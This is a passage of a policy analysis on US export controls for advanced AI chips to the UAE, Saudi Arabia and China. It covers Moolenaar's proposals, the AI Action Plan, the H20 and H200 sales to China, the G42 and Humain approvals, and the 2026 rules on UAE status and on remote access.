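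Lutnick's testimony weakens the argument that Gulf buyers would turn to Huawei in the short term. Asked how many advanced chips China would make in 2025, he guessed about 200,000. G42 alone reportedly stood to receive 100,000 Nvidia chips a year. To match that, Huawei would have had to supply one Emirati company with half of China's output while China's own AI firms were short of chips. Coons told Lutnick at the same hearing that he did not accept the argument, though he acknowledged that other officials had made it. A Gulf buyer that chose Huawei would also have faced the BIS guidance against using Ascend chips anywhere in the world.

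Sacks's case is stronger over five years, because Chinese chip production could grow and a country that expects Washington to refuse to sell it chips has a reason to start working with Huawei early. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told The Hill that countries worried about American restrictions were already looking to China.

Even so, this is an argument for selling chips, which Moolenaar supported, and not for any particular terms of sale. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the United States could ask for a lot because it probably had more leverage than it would have again for years. AI chips last only three to five years, so Washington could threaten to refuse replacements to a buyer that broke the rules.

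It is less clear that the administration could get everything Moolenaar wanted. He said partners "must choose sides", but Goodrich expected the Gulf states to keep hedging between the United States and China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also considered a full break with Chinese AI unrealistic and suggested narrower demands, such as moving the Emirati government's TAMM services platform off Tencent's cloud. Such demands seem easier to achieve and to check.

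Eight Senate Democrats (2025) went further than Moolenaar and urged the administration to reconsider the deals altogether. They argued that American start-ups would have to wait longer for chips and that Trump was profiting from Gulf purchases of his family's cryptocurrencies, two points Moolenaar did not raise in his letter.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration came closest to meeting one of Moolenaar's requests in its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, less than four weeks after his letter. The plan asked Commerce, the White House science office and the National Security Council to "explore" with industry how location verification could show that no advanced chips had ended up in countries of concern. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) quotes the passage.

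"Explore" is much weaker than "require". An agency could comply by holding meetings, and the passage did not require manufacturers to do anything. The main sponsors of the Chip Security Act still welcomed it, though the plan did not say how the technology would work or what it would cost, according to Reuters (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whom Moolenaar had copied on his letter, said the following month that chip smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should".

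In October, Cotton (2025) was still urging Lutnick to act on the passage and proposed testing anti-diversion technology in Malaysia. The plan also did nothing about remote access. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* found no restrictions on cloud services in it.

### Direct sales to China

By then the administration had decided to allow some AI chip sales directly to China. In April 2025 it had banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed the ban in July. It later agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2025).

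This weakened the case for the Gulf safeguards, because guarding a chip in Abu Dhabi does less good if a Chinese company can buy a similar one from Nvidia. The safeguards still mattered for the newest chips, which the administration continued to withhold from China. Moolenaar now also had to argue about which chips Washington should let companies sell directly to China.

Moolenaar objected to the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in a July 18 letter. Supporters of the sale compared the H20 with better American chips, and he replied that it should be compared with what China could mass-produce. By that standard the H20 was a large improvement, especially in memory, which matters for running finished models. But in the same letter he suggested a "floating technical benchmark" just above China's own level, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining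 U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025).

On August 25 he turned this suggestion into a full proposal in another letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published. The proposal would let American companies sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best China made at commercial scale. BIS would set the threshold from an annual intelligence assessment, using processing performance, performance density, the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth. China's total compute, from its own and imported chips together, could not exceed 10 per cent of America's.

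If the United States has 100 units of compute, China is allowed up to 10. If China makes 4 units itself, BIS can license 6 more, or only 3 if China's own production rises to 7. The allowance could be large. Moolenaar estimated that American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025, against Huawei's 200,000. If all the chips were equally powerful and China had no others, it could import 1.2 million, more than twice the UAE's reported annual number. The true figure would depend on the power of the chips and on how many China already had.

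In June, however, Moolenaar had set a goal of "0%" of advanced American compute falling into Chinese hands. The two positions are consistent if "advanced" means anything above the August threshold, or if "falling into" refers to smuggling rather than licensed sales. Neither reading is fully satisfactory, because in August he described his plan as covering sales of "advanced U.S. AI chips".

His June and August positions on remote access are harder to reconcile. In June he wanted to keep all Chinese companies and nationals out of advanced data centres with American technology. In August he was willing to let Chinese customers rent chips below the threshold from American cloud companies, if the companies checked identities, logged each job, and refused military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model. Much like Sacks, he argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American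 technology. Most likely, he still wanted no Chinese access to the most powerful chips, but offered Lutnick a compromise on the rest once H20 sales were going ahead anyway.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia would bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, pay a 25 per cent tariff when they arrived, and then export them under licence. This description comes from a letter by senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees, who consider the arrangement an unconstitutional export tax (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

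White House officials reportedly justified the decision by pointing to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which they found performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system. If Huawei had caught up, the threshold in Moolenaar's August proposal would have allowed the H200. In a December 12 letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Moolenaar argued that Huawei had not caught up. Its system needed 384 chips to beat Nvidia's 72, and the critical parts of those chips came from Taiwan and South Korea, some of them through a shell company. He expected Huawei's next chip, which it would have to make in China, to be worse. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by January 15, 2026. The day before that deadline, Moolenaar (2026) wrote again, worried that Chinese orders would use up scarce memory chips that American customers needed, and asked for a briefing on that too.

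Lutnick defended the policy before senators in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. He said that China was not getting the best American chips and that, as he understood it, Beijing had not yet let its cloud companies buy any H200s because it wanted them to invest in domestic chips. If so, the policy had not yet added to China's compute, but it was not making China dependent on American chips either.

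## What did the approvals require, and how far have the deals got?

In July 2025 the Commerce Department did not plan to approve AI chip shipments to G42, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*. Four months later the department approved sales to both G42 and Humain. In July 2026 it eased the rules for the UAE, letting G42 buy AI chips without a licence, but it made no such change for Saudi Arabia.

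### The November 2025 approvals

The department announced its decision on November 19, 2025 (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Presumably, a buyer could instead choose a larger number of weaker chips, or chips from another maker. The latter option would help Humain, which had also made a deal with AMD.

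These purchases were large but well short of the plans of May 2025. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of what it had reportedly been promised for a single year. Humain's purchase was nearly twice the size of its first Nvidia order, but the company wanted several hundred thousand chips over five years. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips and draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks and draw about 70 megawatts. If G42 put them all in the Abu Dhabi campus, they would use about 7 per cent of the campus's first gigawatt of capacity.

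An approval also doesn't show that a company has received its chips or switched them on. Chip exports to the Gulf stalled for a time before the July 2026 rule, according to Just Security, and by then the Iran war had made the region's data centres a target.

The department published few details of the conditions. Its statement said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS would monitor compliance and was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that BIS was still working out some details when it announced the sales. The statement does not specify what the companies had to report or how often, who could rent the chips, or what would happen if a company broke the terms.

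There is some evidence that the private terms imposed real requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that certain UAE companies, which it does not name, have built compliance systems under earlier approvals to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. This description fits the "Regulated Technology Environment" that the UAE's ambassador had promised. It covers theft and smuggling but does not mention remote customers.

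If the private terms did not cover those customers, the general export rules did little to restrict them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November 2026, a data centre could therefore generally rent chips to a customer in a country to which the chips could not be shipped. The May 2025 guidance on training models for Chinese companies was a partial exception, but whether it applied depended on what the American participants knew. So in 2025 the most important protection against Chinese remote access would have had to come from the private terms, which the public could not read.

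### The July 2026 UAE rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring individual licences for many chip sales to the UAE. BIS did this with a new rule that moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4, which mark concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and into A:5, a group of close partners that includes the United Kingdom and Australia.

The UAE's move to A:5 would by itself have let almost anyone there buy chips freely. The rules require a licence to send the most advanced chips to any destination, but BIS was enforcing that requirement only for certain D groups and for companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS therefore wrote a special restriction for the UAE, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A chip still needs a licence unless the final recipient and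 every end user are on an approved list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes this as the same licence requirement that applied under D:4, with three categories of exempt recipients.

| Buyer | Can it receive AI chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
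| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm | No | BIS intends to review its applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | No | They can ask BIS to add them to the list |

The rule does not limit how many chips approved buyers can receive, so G42, which had permission for 35,000 in November 2025, could buy any number eight months later. The rule also does not require approved companies to report where their chips are or who is using them. BIS may still hold G42 to promises it made under its earlier approvals, but this is not stated in the rule.

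G42 still needs a licence to pass its chips to an unapproved company in Dubai. Under the rule, a place on the list also "does not overcome" separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users. Morgan Lewis adds that a company can break the law by going ahead while aware of a "high probability" of a violation. But BIS has given up a chance to ask questions before a shipment leaves. It expected to receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all kinds of goods.

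The requirement that every end user be approved probably did not cover G42's cloud customers. BIS did not regard renting computing power as an export, so it could treat G42 as the user of a chip even when someone else was running a program on it.

The move to A:5 matters more for other goods, because it opens up the Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception. Under this exception, approved recipients can get some military items, satellites and industrial technology if exporters meet conditions and keep records. The eight American companies can use it, though G42 and Core42 cannot. BIS expects the American companies to use it to import security equipment for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras.

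#### Can G42 become an American company?

G42's approval lasts 270 days. BIS says in its explanation of the rule that G42 and Core42 must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Morgan Lewis noted that BIS doesn't define the phrase. G42 plans to become a U.S. company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*.

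If the definition only required G42 to register a parent company in Delaware, American courts and regulators would have more power over it, but Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman and the ruling family could keep its stake. If BIS required American ownership or management, the change would come closer to Lutnick's promise that American companies would run the data centres. BIS could also just extend the approval, which the rule lets it do by giving notice.

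The approved list can also grow quickly. When a company asks to join, the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require the commerce secretary to consult the Pentagon. Under the rule, BIS will consider the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record.

MGX still needs a licence for each transaction, because BIS mentions favourable review only in its explanation of the regulation, not in the regulation itself. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* likewise names G42 and Core42 as the only approved Emirati companies. However, BIS is unlikely to refuse MGX a licence after publicly promising it favourable treatment.

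### The reasons for the rule and the objections to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly diplomatic and military reasons for easing export controls for the UAE. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026) likewise reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that the UAE was becoming more important to Washington's strategy on Iran. BIS also said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its data-centre investment with investment in the United States.

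These are reasons to reward an ally, but they give little evidence of whether G42 can keep chips away from China. BIS offers a bit more in the rule itself, where it calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and says that BIS keeps an export control officer there who works with local authorities. It gives no inspection results or enforcement figures. That same month, BIS's chief was saying that enforcement was understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

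The administration ignored career staff at Commerce who had warned against the change, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Politico relied on three former officials who knew of the staff's reports and two other people familiar with the matter. The reports are not public, so it is hard to judge how much of the warning concerned AI chips rather than the drones, satellites and other goods the rule also covers.

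Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, took up the warnings in an August 5 letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside all four of the international groups that coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology. She also called it a leading transshipment hub for goods diverted to China and the Middle East, and asked whether Commerce had studied the risk that people linked to China's military or intelligence agencies would get access to G42's chips.

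Her point about the four groups is a strong objection to easing controls on missile and chemical technology, which is what most of those groups deal with. It has less force for AI chips, since the UAE's chip sales depend on the approved list and not on A:5 status alone. For chips, the record of G42 and of the UAE matters more:

- The Financial Times reported that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology to China to upgrade missiles*. It included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American intelligence agencies reportedly learned of this in 2022.
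- Intercepted communications showed that China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Warren quoted.
- A source told Reuters in early 2025 that smugglers were sending AI chips to China from the UAE, as well as from Malaysia and Singapore, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

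The missile report is more serious than anything in Gallagher's 2024 letter because it alleges a transfer, not just a relationship. But it rests on unnamed sources and describes events before G42 promised to leave Huawei. The intercepts concern what China wanted rather than G42's conduct. The smuggling report came before the Gulf deals.

Nobody has publicly documented the diversion of a chip sold under the 2025 deals. Neither Warren's letter nor a similar one from House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks cites a case. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that no chips have been diverted, because the reporting terms are secret and BIS says it lacks staff.

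In an August 19 letter to Lutnick, Democrats Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked how the UAE had changed its conduct towards China to justify the upgrade (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also requested the text of any agreements between the US and the UAE on diversion, which would resolve many of the open questions about the conditions. They gave Lutnick until September 2 to reply.

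Moolenaar is not known to have commented publicly on either the November 2025 approvals or the July 2026 rule.

#### World Liberty Financial

The Democrats also raised a possible conflict of interest. According to Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company co-founded by Trump's sons, in January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration. They cited reports that the Trump family received about $187 million from the deal, which became public only a year later. MGX also used World Liberty's dollar-linked cryptocurrency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July 2026 that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. According to the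 two Democrats, he did not say whether Lutnick had. Their letter and Warren's give reasons to investigate, but neither offers direct evidence that the investment influenced the rule.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Humain did not get the same treatment as G42. Saudi Arabia remains in country group D:4, so BIS requires licences for advanced chips, and the country has no list of exempt buyers. Humain will need further approval to buy more than the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, and BIS can add or tighten conditions at that point. Given the size of Humain's plans, this gives Washington considerable leverage.

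Saudi Arabia could get a similar rule. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington considers similar treatment for other Gulf countries. But the UAE got its rule partly because it helped in the war with Iran, and a Saudi version would also have to specify who qualifies. Humain belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, so an exemption limited to government agencies, on the UAE model, would exclude it unless BIS named it separately.

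### New limits on remote access

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to issue a full replacement for the diffusion rule and would write narrower rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis. One of them, the November 2026 rule on remote access, affects both Gulf countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to release it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

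The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the seller knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Computing power for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

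This requirement applies to G42 even though it is on the approved list. Under the July rule, approved companies must still obey the restrictions in part 744 of the export regulations, which include the new control in section 744.24. G42 can therefore import chips for its other customers without a licence, but would need one if it planned to rent a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

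"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the H100 scores about 15,840 (990 × 16) and the B200 about 36,000 (2,250 × 16). The threshold is therefore:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s

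This is less than 1 per cent of the 35,000 more powerful chips that each Gulf company could buy in November 2025. A few hundred chips could still run a finished model for many users or train a modest one. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres networked to work as a unit, but a Chinese company might stay below the threshold by renting a little computing power from each of several unconnected sites.

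To counter shell companies, the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security will also consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including a downgrade of their export status, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The UAE could therefore lose the position it gained in July.

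Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain a licence, or until mid-February 2027. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports. G42's approval expires seven weeks after that deadline, so BIS will be able to review the company's customers before deciding whether to renew.
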